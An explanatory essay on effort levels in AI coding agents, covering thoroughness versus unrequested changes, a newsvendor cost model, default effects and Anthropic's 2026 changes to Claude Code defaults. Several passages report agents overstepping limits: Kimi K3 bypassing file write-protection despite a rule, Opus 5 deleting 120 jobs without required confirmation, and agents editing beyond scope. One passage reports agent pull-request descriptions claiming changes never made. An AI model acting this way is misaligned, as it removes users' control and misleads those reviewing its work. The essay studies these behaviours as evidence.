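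Tests can also fail to separate the two questions. In one Anthropic test, the model investigates a failing job on a group of computers and can take a computer out of service. The evidence is confusing, and the correct decision is always to take no action. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 because it was generally more hesitant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly. An agent could pass every problem by doing nothing, so Ann couldn't tell from a higher score at some effort level whether the agent had become more careful or only more passive.

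The available results suggest that effort strongly affects thoroughness on difficult tasks and has a mixed effect on overreach. Higher effort makes Opus 5 add more to a real task, if Anthropic's explanation is right, but has no clear effect on unnecessary edits in GPT-5.4 mini. The two models come from different providers, so neither result is a good guide to how a third model would behave.

### Thorough work within bounds

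A scope instruction could let Ann keep the checks of a high effort level without the rewritten modules. On FrontierCode, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a short instruction to stay within the scope of the task, and this "recovered performance on most of these tasks". Anthropic concludes that the lower scores aren't mainly due to a limitation of the model. It later reported that a similar instruction reduced additions by Fable 5.1 without a measurable loss of task success.

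"Most" could mean 55% of the tasks or 95%, and Anthropic doesn't give the figure. The recovery is also weak evidence of whether the instruction made the model do too little on other tasks. Still, the result is hard to explain if thoroughness and reach always move together, because the model should then have lost about as much from unfinished work as it gained from avoiding penalties.

Gloaguen and colleagues report more detailed numbers. They tested GPT-5.4 mini (at extra-high effort) and Sonnet 4.6 with the same four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the already repaired code alone.

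| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the bug report | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the problem | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| First reproduce the problem, then resolve it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| First reproduce the problem, then resolve it or make no change if it is already fixed | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Changing the prompt's wording made a difference of up to 52 percentage points in GPT-5.4 mini, while changing the effort level made a difference of about four. Asking the model to check first made its results worse unless the prompt also allowed it to change nothing. When the bugs were real, the prompt that allowed this didn't reduce the number of bugs either model fixed by more than the margin of error, which is close to what Ann wants.

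The same prompt made the agents do worse on code that somebody had already tried and failed to repair. In 150 such cases, all of which still needed a change, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone 77.3% of the time with only the bug report and 93.6% of the time with this prompt. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. If one of Ann's colleagues had already half-repaired the date parser, an agent with this prompt would be more likely to conclude that it had nothing to do. The prompt's wording produced the trade between truncated work and overreach that the hypothesis expects from effort.

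Clear prohibitions work better with some models than others. Lim and Neo repeated their write-protection scenario with a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and reasoned that it needed "to work around it". Opus 5 also justified breaking a rule in one of Anthropic's simulated sessions. It had to get fresh confirmation before deleting anything, but it decided that the user's earlier request to clean up was enough and deleted 120 jobs.

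Ann can therefore probably get thorough work that stays within bounds by combining high effort with a scope instruction, provided she can state the boundary plainly and her model follows it. For example, she could write "Change nothing outside the date parser." "Make only necessary changes" is riskier because the agent has to decide what is necessary, and the half-repaired code shows that it can judge this badly.

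A proper test would run the same tasks at every effort level, with and without the instruction. It would separately score the requested work, the changes outside it and the honesty of the final report. Some tasks should require a change in a neighbouring module; otherwise, an agent that always edits a single file would look perfect. The instruction would pass if, at high effort, the agent completed as many tasks as it does without the instruction and made as few unrequested changes as it does at low effort.

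Such a test would also need about 2,000 independent runs per effort level, ten times as many as Gloaguen and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 61.5% and 65.8%. Anthropic already has FrontierCode results for Opus 5 at all five levels and has rerun at least some of the tasks with the instruction. If it published the test results and scope penalties for those runs separately, Ann could see how much more work goes unfinished with the instruction, at least for that model.

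## Can users choose a better level than a fixed default would give them?

A setting helps Ann or Ben only if the level they pick suits their work better than the provider's default. How often they have to pick well depends on how much harm their bad picks do and how close the default already is to what they need. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### How often does a user have to be right?

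Suppose every task needs between 0 and 100 units of work, with every amount equally likely, and the agent does exactly as many units as its level specifies. Two users, Ben and Ann, each have to choose a level before they know what a task needs. Ben loses 4 for each missing unit and 1 for each excess unit, while Ann loses 1 for each missing unit and 4 for each excess unit. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to order newspapers without knowing how many people will want one.

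At a level L, L% of tasks need no more than L units, and the other (100 − L)% need more. Raising the level by one unit saves Ben 4 on the tasks that need more and costs him 1 on the rest. He should keep raising it until the two balance:

4 × (100 − L) = 1 × L, so L = 80

Under the newsvendor rule, the best level covers a share of tasks equal to the penalty for a missing unit divided by the sum of the penalties for a missing unit and an extra one. Here that share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. For Ann it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so she should choose 20.

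We can calculate the expected loss from the same shares. A fraction (100 − L)/100 of tasks falls short, by (100 − L)/2 units on average, so the average shortfall over all tasks is (100 − L)²/200. Likewise, the average excess over all tasks is L²/200. Multiplying these by the costs gives the following losses per task.

| Level | Missing units | Excess units | Ben's loss | Ann's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
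| 20 | 32 | 2 | 130 | 40 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 80 | 2 | 32 | 40 | 130 |

With a shared default of 50, each of the two users loses 62.5. If both choose well, each loses only 40. But if Ben mistakenly picks 20, perhaps to save money, he loses 130, more than twice as much as with the default.

If Ben picks 20 with probability p and 80 otherwise, his expected loss is 40 + 90p. This equals the default's loss of 62.5 when p is 0.25, so he would do better without the setting if he picked the wrong level more than a quarter of the time. A default closer to his needs is harder to beat. With a default of 60, his loss would be 50, so the setting would help him only if he picked the wrong level less than one time in nine.

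Even at the right level, Ben has a loss of 40, because tasks differ and he doesn't know in advance how much work each will need. At 80, most tasks get more work than they need, and a fifth are left unfinished. Only information about the particular task could reduce this loss.

The model simplifies by putting missing and excess work on one scale, although an agent can do too little and too much in the same run. It also assumes that people use the setting, know how much each kind of error matters to them and can correct a bad choice.

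### Do people change the setting?

Most evidence suggests that few users choose a better level than the default. On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Dataconomy's *openai now gives all gpt 5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman used these figures to explain why OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning use. AI blogger Willison (2025) was more struck by the earlier figures, which showed how few people had used the old model menu to switch from GPT-4o.

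These are daily figures, so someone who picked a reasoning model once a week would be counted on only one day in seven. GPT-5 also came with an Auto mode that could turn on reasoning without the user asking, so part of the increase may not come from users' choices. The figures also concern a choice between models, not effort levels. Still, on a typical day before GPT-5, at least 93% of Plus users did not use a reasoning model, even though their subscription included one.

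A setting can't help many users if few of them change it. If 7% of users with Ben's costs chose a level and all chose correctly, the average loss in the model would fall only from 62.5 to 60.9.

The best evidence on effort menus comes from a change that Anthropic later reversed. In early March 2026, it lowered the default effort level in Claude Code from high to medium, because at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic then added startup notices about the setting and made the effort selector more visible, "but most users retained the medium effort default". It restored the high default on 7 April, after users said they would rather start high and lower the level for simple tasks.

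Anthropic gives no percentage, and "most" could include many people who liked the faster replies. But at least some hadn't noticed the change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog and displayed the effort level the first few times people opened the program. One user replied that he hadn't known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

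Research on defaults in other areas helps explain why people leave a setting alone. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement plan funded from wages. Employees had previously needed to sign up, but after the change the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. The plan's financial terms stayed the same. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* reports that participation among new employees more than doubled.

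Many of these employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had preselected, even though few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea suggest the reasons were inertia and a belief that the default was the company's advice. The second reason applies quite directly to effort menus, because Anthropic labels its recommended level "Default".

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *For Better or for Worse*, found that half of the automatically enrolled participants still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund after three years. Automatic enrollment got more people to save, but many of them saved little and invested conservatively, so the average amount saved changed little. It mainly helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing. A default of moderate effort could similarly protect the users who would have chosen worst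 but leave people like Ben below the level they need.

Estimates of the general strength of default effects have been controversial. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School summarises the result as a shift of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations toward the preselected option. By a standard conversion, a shift of 0.68 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. But the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

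Researchers later disagreed about how well nudges work in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option available. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In a 2022 reply, Maier and colleagues argued that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and when they corrected for this, the average effect fell to 0.04. The corrected average covers reminders and labels as well as defaults, and Maier and colleagues considered the evidence undecided for the group of nudges that includes defaults. This dispute matters less for the retirement studies, because they tracked what employees did with their own wages over several years. However, those studies cover only a few companies and a decision that most people find tedious.

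Differences in how long people take to decide may explain some of the disagreement. In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* found that people clearly favored a preselected option when they had to decide quickly, but favored it little or not at all when they had longer. Few users are likely to deliberate over a menu next to the send button, so a default effort level probably has a relatively strong effect on what they choose.

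### Can people tell what a task needs?

If Ben could tell before starting which tasks need fewer than 50 units and which need more, the newsvendor rule would give a level of 40 for the small tasks and 90 for the large ones, halving his expected loss from 40 to 20. But when he sorts a task wrongly, his average loss is 65 for a small task run at 90 and 140 for a large one run at 40. If he sorts wrongly more than about 24% of the time, he would do better to leave the level at 80 for every task.

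Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, offer some evidence of how well people can judge which tasks will take an agent more work. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Experts had already estimated how long each repair would take a professional developer. Their ranking agreed only modestly with the number of tokens the agents used, with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour, while 11.1% of the repairs rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average one rated at under 15 minutes.

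Those outliers are rarer than 24%, which is somewhat encouraging for users who only want to separate very small tasks from very large ones. Most repairs lie between these extremes, where the groups overlap heavily. Token use is also an imperfect measure of need, since an agent can waste tokens on an easy task. Among four runs on the same repair, the longest typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, so even someone who judged difficulty perfectly couldn't predict a single run's token use exactly.

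The models are also poor at estimating how much effort a task needs. When Bai and colleagues asked them to predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* had models pick an effort level from the task description alone, and the results were not consistently better than assigning levels at random. Ann therefore can't simply leave the choice to the agent.

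Ann may learn more from a short trial than from the description. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can help predict the cost of a new coding task, and that a careful task specification can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. Her sentence about the date parser may therefore both set the scope and make the amount of work less uncertain.

### Can people learn from the result?

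A user who chooses badly at first can find a good level by trial and error only if the result shows whether the level was wrong, and for effort it often doesn't. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compares effort to what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyers can't judge how much of it they needed even after receiving it. A car owner who pays for a new gearbox and finds that the car now runs well still doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

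The study ran eight models at different levels on the same tasks to measure what users can't see. On repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol completed at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Someone who always used xhigh would have seen these repairs succeed without learning that low effort would have produced them for about a fifth of the price. A level's name can also mislead users. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, "none" cost 4.58 times as much as low, because the agent stopped reasoning but made four times as many calls to the model.

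Users who learn only from visible failures will tend to raise the level over time, because unfinished work shows that it is too low and there is no equally obvious sign that it is too high. The Hacker News user who lost a day of work has kept Claude Code at max ever since and reports no terrible sessions. Max may suit his work, or high might have served him equally well for less money. Another user replied that at maximum effort the model seems to become "desperate" and start behaving as it does at low effort.

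Users can also miss the failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, an error that violated a requirement or mishandled an unusual input but still passed the checks. The one-line date patch is a similar error. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

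Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so users may not get better at fixing these defects just by delegating more.

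Feedback was more promising. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Practice could explain some of this increase. Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Ann gets no such feedback on her earlier tasks unless a customer complains.

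In the model, Ben chooses too low a level if he overlooks unfinished work. If he notices only 39% of the missing units, he estimates the loss per missing unit at about 1.6 instead of 4, and the newsvendor rule gives him a level of 61. His true loss there is about 49, which is more than the 40 at his best level but less than the default's 62.5. Moderately misjudging his losses therefore hurts him much less than picking the wrong end of the scale.

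Working with an agent may make its results harder to judge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot whose suggestions they had to adapt themselves. The agent helped them finish the first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. An experienced developer can have a milder version of this problem. Thariq Shihipar writes in Anthropic's field guide that after a long session Claude may have done far more than he realised, and reading the changed lines gives him only a light understanding. He has Claude quiz him on the changes and accepts them only once he has answered everything correctly.

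People can also misjudge how much an agent helps them overall. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which developers using the coding tool Cursor overestimated their productivity gains by 20% on average, while their actual productivity fell by 19%. The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the fall is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between impression and measurement is more relevant here, because most users choose an effort level by impression.

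Professionals working on their own projects may check more carefully than participants in a laboratory. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers using an agent on 33 real software issues. They tested or debugged the code themselves in 21 of them, and preferred reading the changed lines to the agent's explanation. This seems wise, though the explanations are usually not badly wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of the changes agents submitted for review. Some descriptions understated the scope of a change or claimed changes the agent had never made.

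Sessions also succeed more often when the user has more expertise in the domain, according to Anthropic's economic research, but the gap between intermediate and expert users is modest. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. However, Anthropic counts evidence such as passing tests as success, and the silent defects in the laboratory also passed their checks.

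### Effort sweeps

Developers can avoid some of these problems with an effort sweep, running the same tasks at every level and comparing the results. A developer of a coding tool might collect 50 past bugs with known solutions and run each several times per level, keeping the prompt and model the same. The developer can then count unfinished repairs, unrequested changes and costs, and use those figures to apply the newsvendor rule.

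The effect of an effort setting can differ between models from the same provider. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 difficult software repairs in Claude Code. Opus 5 solved 17 at low effort, 18 at high and 16 at xhigh, so low effort would have been a sensible choice. Sonnet 5 solved 12, 19 and 17 at the same levels, so low effort looks like a mistake for that model. With only 25 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so the test can detect a large drop at low effort but can't show whether high or xhigh is better.

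Results from testing effort levels in one product are also weak evidence about another. In a separate test, Weinberger and Hozez used software to adjust Sonnet 5's effort level during a task. This reduced costs by about 75% in a program called DeepSeek Harness, which requested heavy reasoning by default, and by about 19% in Claude Code.

Repeating each task matters as much as having many tasks. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis in particle physics, ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times at each of four effort levels on one task and compared its scores with an expert's analysis. At low effort, no run scored above 11%. At medium, the default, the three runs ranged from 8% to 89%. The averages were 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max, but with so few runs these differences could easily be due to chance. Runs cost an average of $34 at medium and $69 at max. A developer could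 reasonably conclude that low effort is insufficient and that max hasn't been shown to be worth its higher price.

The sweep also needs a reliable way to check the results. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* tested Opus 5 at all five levels on two programming tasks. The researchers chose the second task because the agent had completed only 29 of its 31 operations, which seemed to leave room for improvement, but both apparent failures were caused by errors in the researchers' own checking program. A developer who trusted that program might have paid for higher effort to fix mistakes the agent hadn't made.

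Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows that even a provider can choose a level its users dislike. Its tests before the March change found that medium effort was slightly less intelligent than high effort and much faster on most tasks. In April, it added an instruction to keep Claude Code's final replies under 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing revealed no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A sweep of levels measures only the qualities it scores on the tasks it includes. If rare, difficult sessions matter more to users than they count in the test set, the level that scores best may still be the wrong one for them.

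Individual users usually see one result at one level. Anthropic's training site suggests running a regular task at the default level, noting how long it took and how much the answer needed revising, then repeating it one level lower, and doing this for three types of task. This is better than guessing, and a user who does the same kind of work every week may learn something from it, but a single pair of runs often fails to show which level is better. If the default level succeeds 80% of the time and the lower one 60%, a pair of runs will favor the default 32% of the time and the lower level 12% of the time. In the other 56% of cases, both runs will succeed or both will fail, and the user would conclude that the two levels perform the same.

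### Starting low and checking

Another approach, called laddering, doesn't require predicting what the task needs. It starts at the lowest level and repeats the task at the highest only if the first result fails a check. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, laddering solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark. The median saving across models was 15.5% on one set of software repairs. On a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its costs fell by 30.5%, but four of the eight models cost more with laddering on those tasks.

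The comparison favors laddering, because it allows a second attempt after a failure and the fixed level allows only one attempt. Some of the extra successes may come from trying twice, regardless of the level. Laddering also used the benchmark's grader to decide whether to try again, while Ann has only her tests and her own judgment. The one-line patch would pass the test she asked the agent to fix, so the ladder would stop at the first step and report success.

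In the newsvendor model, if Ben restarts from scratch at level 100 after a failed check, he loses 50 on average whatever level he tries first, the same as if he always worked at 100. Laddering saved money in practice because low effort already solved many of the tasks. It would help Ben much more if the agent could continue from where it stopped. With a perfect check after every 10 units, he would never have unfinished work and would pay for only five excess units on average. His loss would fall from 40 to 5, so a good test of the finished work is worth more to him than a better guess about the level.

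Waiting time can also change which approach is cheapest. When *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* valued users' time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on the command-line tasks. Laddering saved 4.8% compared with xhigh on the provider's bill alone, but 19.5% with waiting included. The waiting cost applies to Ann, who sits at her screen, but not to Ben, who is asleep, so the same levels have different total costs for them even if both pay the same prices.

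### A general preference or a choice for each task?

Anthropic gives users two pieces of advice that are hard to follow at once. Hallie recommends using the default for most tasks and treating effort as a general preference rather than deciding it for each task. She describes the default as matching what most people would want to spend. The training site also recommends starting with the default, but says "no single balance fits all work" and that the key is to match effort to what the task demands.

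The two are compatible if users choose by how much harm an error would do and leave the amount of work to the agent. The evidence suggests that people are poor at predicting how much work a task needs, but Ann knows that a mistake in the payment system would be serious. The newsvendor rule requires her to know only how much harm errors would do. That changes with the project far more often than with the task, and a shared default can't reflect it.

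Hallie also explains how to diagnose a bad result. If Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, the user should raise the effort level. If it had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, a more capable model is the better fix. This can spare users the cost of a higher level that wouldn't help. The method assumes the user knows which files Claude read and which tests it ran, and has noticed that the result is wrong.

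A general preference can also stay in effect after the work it was meant for. Cherny notes that a level set in Claude Code carries over to later sessions. Suppose Ann chooses 20 for the bank and divides her tasks equally between it and her weekend project, where her costs are the same as Ben's. If she changes the level whenever she changes projects, she loses 40 per task. If she forgets to change it, she loses 40 per task at the bank and 130 on the weekend project, an average of 85, which is more than she would have lost by keeping the default.

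## What does the provider still decide?

Ann can pick an effort level, but Anthropic chooses which levels exist and how much work each one involves. It also decides which level applies when nobody picks one, whether users can switch thinking off, and how much money or usage allowance it charges for each level. It has changed all of these since the start of 2026, often several at once when it released a new model.

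### Levels and defaults

Providers add and remove effort levels. Anthropic introduced "xhigh" with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and a user who selects it on the older Opus 4.6 gets "high" instead. OpenAI dropped "none" for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and tells developers to send "low" instead. Developers who chose "none" to avoid paying for reasoning can't avoid it on these two models.

The default depends on both the model and the product. The table compares Claude Code with Anthropic's API, the interface that developers' own programs send requests to. It follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, except for the thinking entry for Opus 4.8, which dates from June. The Claude Code column comes from Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

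| Model | API default | Claude Code default | Thinking in the API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | High | High, after a period at medium in spring 2026 | Can be off |
| Opus 4.7 | High | Xhigh | Can be off |
| Opus 4.8 | High | High | Off unless the request turns it on |
| Opus 5 | High | High | Can be off at high effort and below |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | Medium | Always on |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | Medium | At high effort and below, can be limited to the steps between tool calls |
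| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Medium | Can be off at high effort and below |
| Fable 5.1 | High | High | Always on |

Claude Code normally sends its own default with each request, so the API's default applies only if the user tells it not to send a level. A developer who tests a prompt on Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and then moves it to their own program goes from medium to high without choosing either level.

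If a developer switches a program from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying an effort level, the program runs one level lower than before. This needn't make the results worse, since Opus 5.5 at medium matched or exceeded Opus 5 at high on coding and office work in Anthropic's tests. The lower level may not save much, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level.

In tests of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that Claude verified more of its work at higher effort levels but also "made more choices on its own", though it gives no numbers. This suggests that when Anthropic changes a default effort level, it also changes how many decisions the agent makes for people who have never opened the effort menu. How often the agent stops early or makes unrequested changes could well differ between the two models' defaults, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

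### Why a saved level can change its meaning

Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, so "high" on one model isn't the same amount of work as "high" on another. For example, Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. It says Sonnet 5.5's levels produce different amounts of thinking from Sonnet 5's, but doesn't say whether they produce more or less.

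The newsvendor model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Ben's best level is 80 units of work, where he loses 40 per task. Suppose "high" means 80 units on his current model and 65 on the next. If he stays on "high", his loss rises to about 46, which he might not notice. If "high" instead falls to 50 units, he loses 62.5, as much as he would lose with the shared default.

Anthropic now limits which models an old effort setting applies to. Earlier versions of Claude Code saved one level for all models, while current versions save one for each. A level saved the old way in a user's own settings still applies to Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and earlier models, but Opus 5.5 and later models start at their own defaults. This stops a label from carrying over after its meaning has changed, but it also discards a deliberate choice. If Ben saved xhigh for his overnight runs under the old system, Opus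 5.5 starts at medium until he chooses again.

Other saved settings apply to every model. When Claude Code's default effort level fell in spring 2026, Torres, in *Claude Code's Hidden Setting That Restores Pre-Nerf Reasoning Quality*, advised users to store the level "high" in an environment variable, a value on their computer that programs read when they start. In current versions, this variable overrides every other way of setting the level, so a user who selects "low" for a small task during a session still runs at "high". Someone who followed the advice and forgot about it now runs Opus 4.7 one level below its default and Opus 5.5 one level above its default.

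The provider can also change a user's model without the user choosing a new one. In its Claude Code changelog, Anthropic (2026) records that on 9 November it began moving saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the newest Fable model, immediately for Pro and Max subscribers, who could switch back with a command. Yet Anthropic advises developers to test Fable 5.2 at several levels instead of carrying over their Fable 5.1 settings, and subscribers who were moved automatically had no chance to do that first.

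A safety filter can have a similar effect mid-session. If the filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code by default reruns it on Opus 4.8 and stays on that model. It also keeps the level at medium, although Opus 4.8 defaults to high. Ann works on a bank's payment system, so her code might well trigger the filter. She would see a notice about the switch, but she would have to know both models' defaults to realise that she was now working below Opus 4.8's default level.

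Agents can also delegate parts of a task to subagents, which may use a different model. Until 3 November 2026, subagents ran at the main session's level. They now run at the level the user saved for the subagent's model, or at that model's default if the user saved none. Suppose Ann sets her session on Opus 5.5 to low, and the agent passes some of the work to Sonnet 5.5. Before the change, the subagent also ran at low. It now runs at medium unless she has saved another level for Sonnet 5.5.

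### What it costs to keep up

The reliable way for a developer to handle recalibration is to repeat the effort sweep for each new model. With 50 tasks, five levels and three runs per task at each level, one sweep takes 750 runs. Anthropic released six Opus models between November 2025 and November 2026, so a developer who adopted each one would have needed five new sweeps, or 3,750 runs. At a dollar per run, those sweeps would cost $3,750, which is affordable for a company but not for Ann's weekend project.

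OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice about which effort level to start with on a new model. OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-6 to keep their current level where the new model supports it. Keeping the level isolates the effect of the new model in a first comparison. Anthropic recommends starting Opus 5.5 at medium, whatever level the developer used on Opus 5, which makes more sense if the same level now produces more thinking. Either way, the developer still has to test whether the level suits their work.

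Prompts need revising too. Anthropic warned in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often and starts fewer subagents than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also splits text into tokens differently, which affects token use at any effort level. The same post describes Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6, but a week later Anthropic called it "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. The two statements may refer to different things, such as short answers and total output, but they would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to keep "be concise" in a prompt.

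Users can put off these problems by staying on an old model, but they have to adjust when the provider retires it. In Claude Code, they can stay on a model by specifying its exact version instead of "opus", a name that Anthropic redirects to newer models over time. Exact names also prevent confusion between colleagues. In November 2026, "opus" meant Opus 5.5 for someone connected directly to Anthropic but Opus 4.6 for someone using Microsoft's cloud service, so the two would get different models with different default levels.

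### Claude Code's default in spring 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, which changed how much work the agent did without changing the model. The API default stayed at high, so Opus 4.6 still started at high effort in developers' own programs.

Two other changes overlapped with this one, so its effect is hard to isolate. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's release notes and its account of the case.

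| Date in 2026 | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| February | Opus 4.6 arrives in Claude Code with high as the default |
| 4 March | The default falls to medium |
| 26 March | A bug begins to delete Claude's earlier thinking on every turn once a session has been idle for an hour |
| 7 April | Anthropic begins to restore the high default |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the bug |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 arrives with xhigh as the default, and Anthropic adds strict length limits to the system prompt |
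| 20 April | Anthropic removes the length limits |
| 20–24 April | Pro and Max subscribers get the high default back on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Anthropic made the March change because high effort caused long waits and Opus 4.6 used up some users' allowances disproportionately fast. Claude Code explained the change in a dialog, and the release notes announced it, as NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* shows, so Torres was wrong to write that Anthropic had made it "silently". In those notes, Anthropic called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and named only Max and Team subscribers, although the April notes show that other groups had also been at medium.

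According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither use by its own staff nor its tests reproduced the problems.

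Anthropic has never published a measured effect of the lower default. The 3% drop in its account came from the length limits of 16 April, a separate change. Complaints from before 26 March can't be due to the bug or the length limits, so they are the best evidence that users disliked medium effort. Later complaints could have any of the three causes. For example, if an agent forgot why it had made an edit, the bug was probably responsible, but if it skipped a test, the cause may have been lower effort.

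The reversal also took longer than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic says it reverted the change on 7 April, but NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94*, a repost of the April release notes, lists only API, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users as returning to high. Pro and Max subscribers followed about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). The lower default lasted about seven weeks for Max subscribers who never changed the setting.

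During those last weeks, such a subscriber's default could skip a level without their choosing it. If they switched from Opus 4.6 to the new Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it went from medium to xhigh.

Anthropic called the March change "the wrong tradeoff" and reset every subscriber's usage limits. It also promised broader tests, trial periods and gradual releases for any future change that might make the product less intelligent. Lowering the default level on an existing model is risky because users lose something they already had. Anthropic introduced the medium default with a stronger model, Opus 5.5, and could show that the new default performed at least as well as the old one on its tests. Ben may still prefer a higher level, but his agent shouldn't become worse at work it used to finish.

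### Letting the model or the service decide

Providers have also tried to spare users this choice by having software judge how much work a request needs. With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, Claude decides at each step whether to think and for how long, and the effort level makes it more or less inclined to think. For the failing test, it might open the test file without thinking, then think at length about which function to repair.

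Adaptive thinking replaced the fixed thinking budgets of earlier Claude models. Users of Opus 4.6 could still choose a fixed budget, but users of Opus 4.7 could not. According to Anthropic's documentation from June 2026, Opus 4.8 ran without thinking unless the developer turned it on. On Opus 5.5, thinking is always on, and the API rejects requests to disable it. On Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, developers can turn thinking off at high effort and below, but users of the Claude app can't.

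Always-on thinking removes one of the user's controls. On models with this design, Anthropic tells people who want less thinking to lower the effort level, which can also mean fewer files read and fewer tests run. A user who wants brief thinking but careful checks can only ask for that combination in the prompt. Anthropic says Claude follows such requests within its effort setting, although Fable 5.2 doesn't always do so.

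When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose, before work began on each message, between a fast model and one that reasons first. The choice depended on how complex the request seemed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Users could get reasoning without knowing that the option existed, and daily use of reasoning models rose sharply in the first days.

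A router has to predict from the request how much work a task will take, and both experts and models have done this poorly. "Fix this failing test" looks equally simple whether the cause is a typo or a fault across three modules. Adaptive thinking has an advantage because the model can think harder after it opens the file and finds the larger problem. But it controls only the thinking. Whether the model edits the neighbouring modules or asks Ann first still depends on its training, the effort level and her instructions.

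Anthropic has extended adaptive thinking to all its recent models and made it mandatory on some, while OpenAI has returned much of the choice to users. Named levels have replaced the Auto option that Raschka could not find. Free users, who gained most from a router that didn't require them to know the options, now have to select Think themselves.

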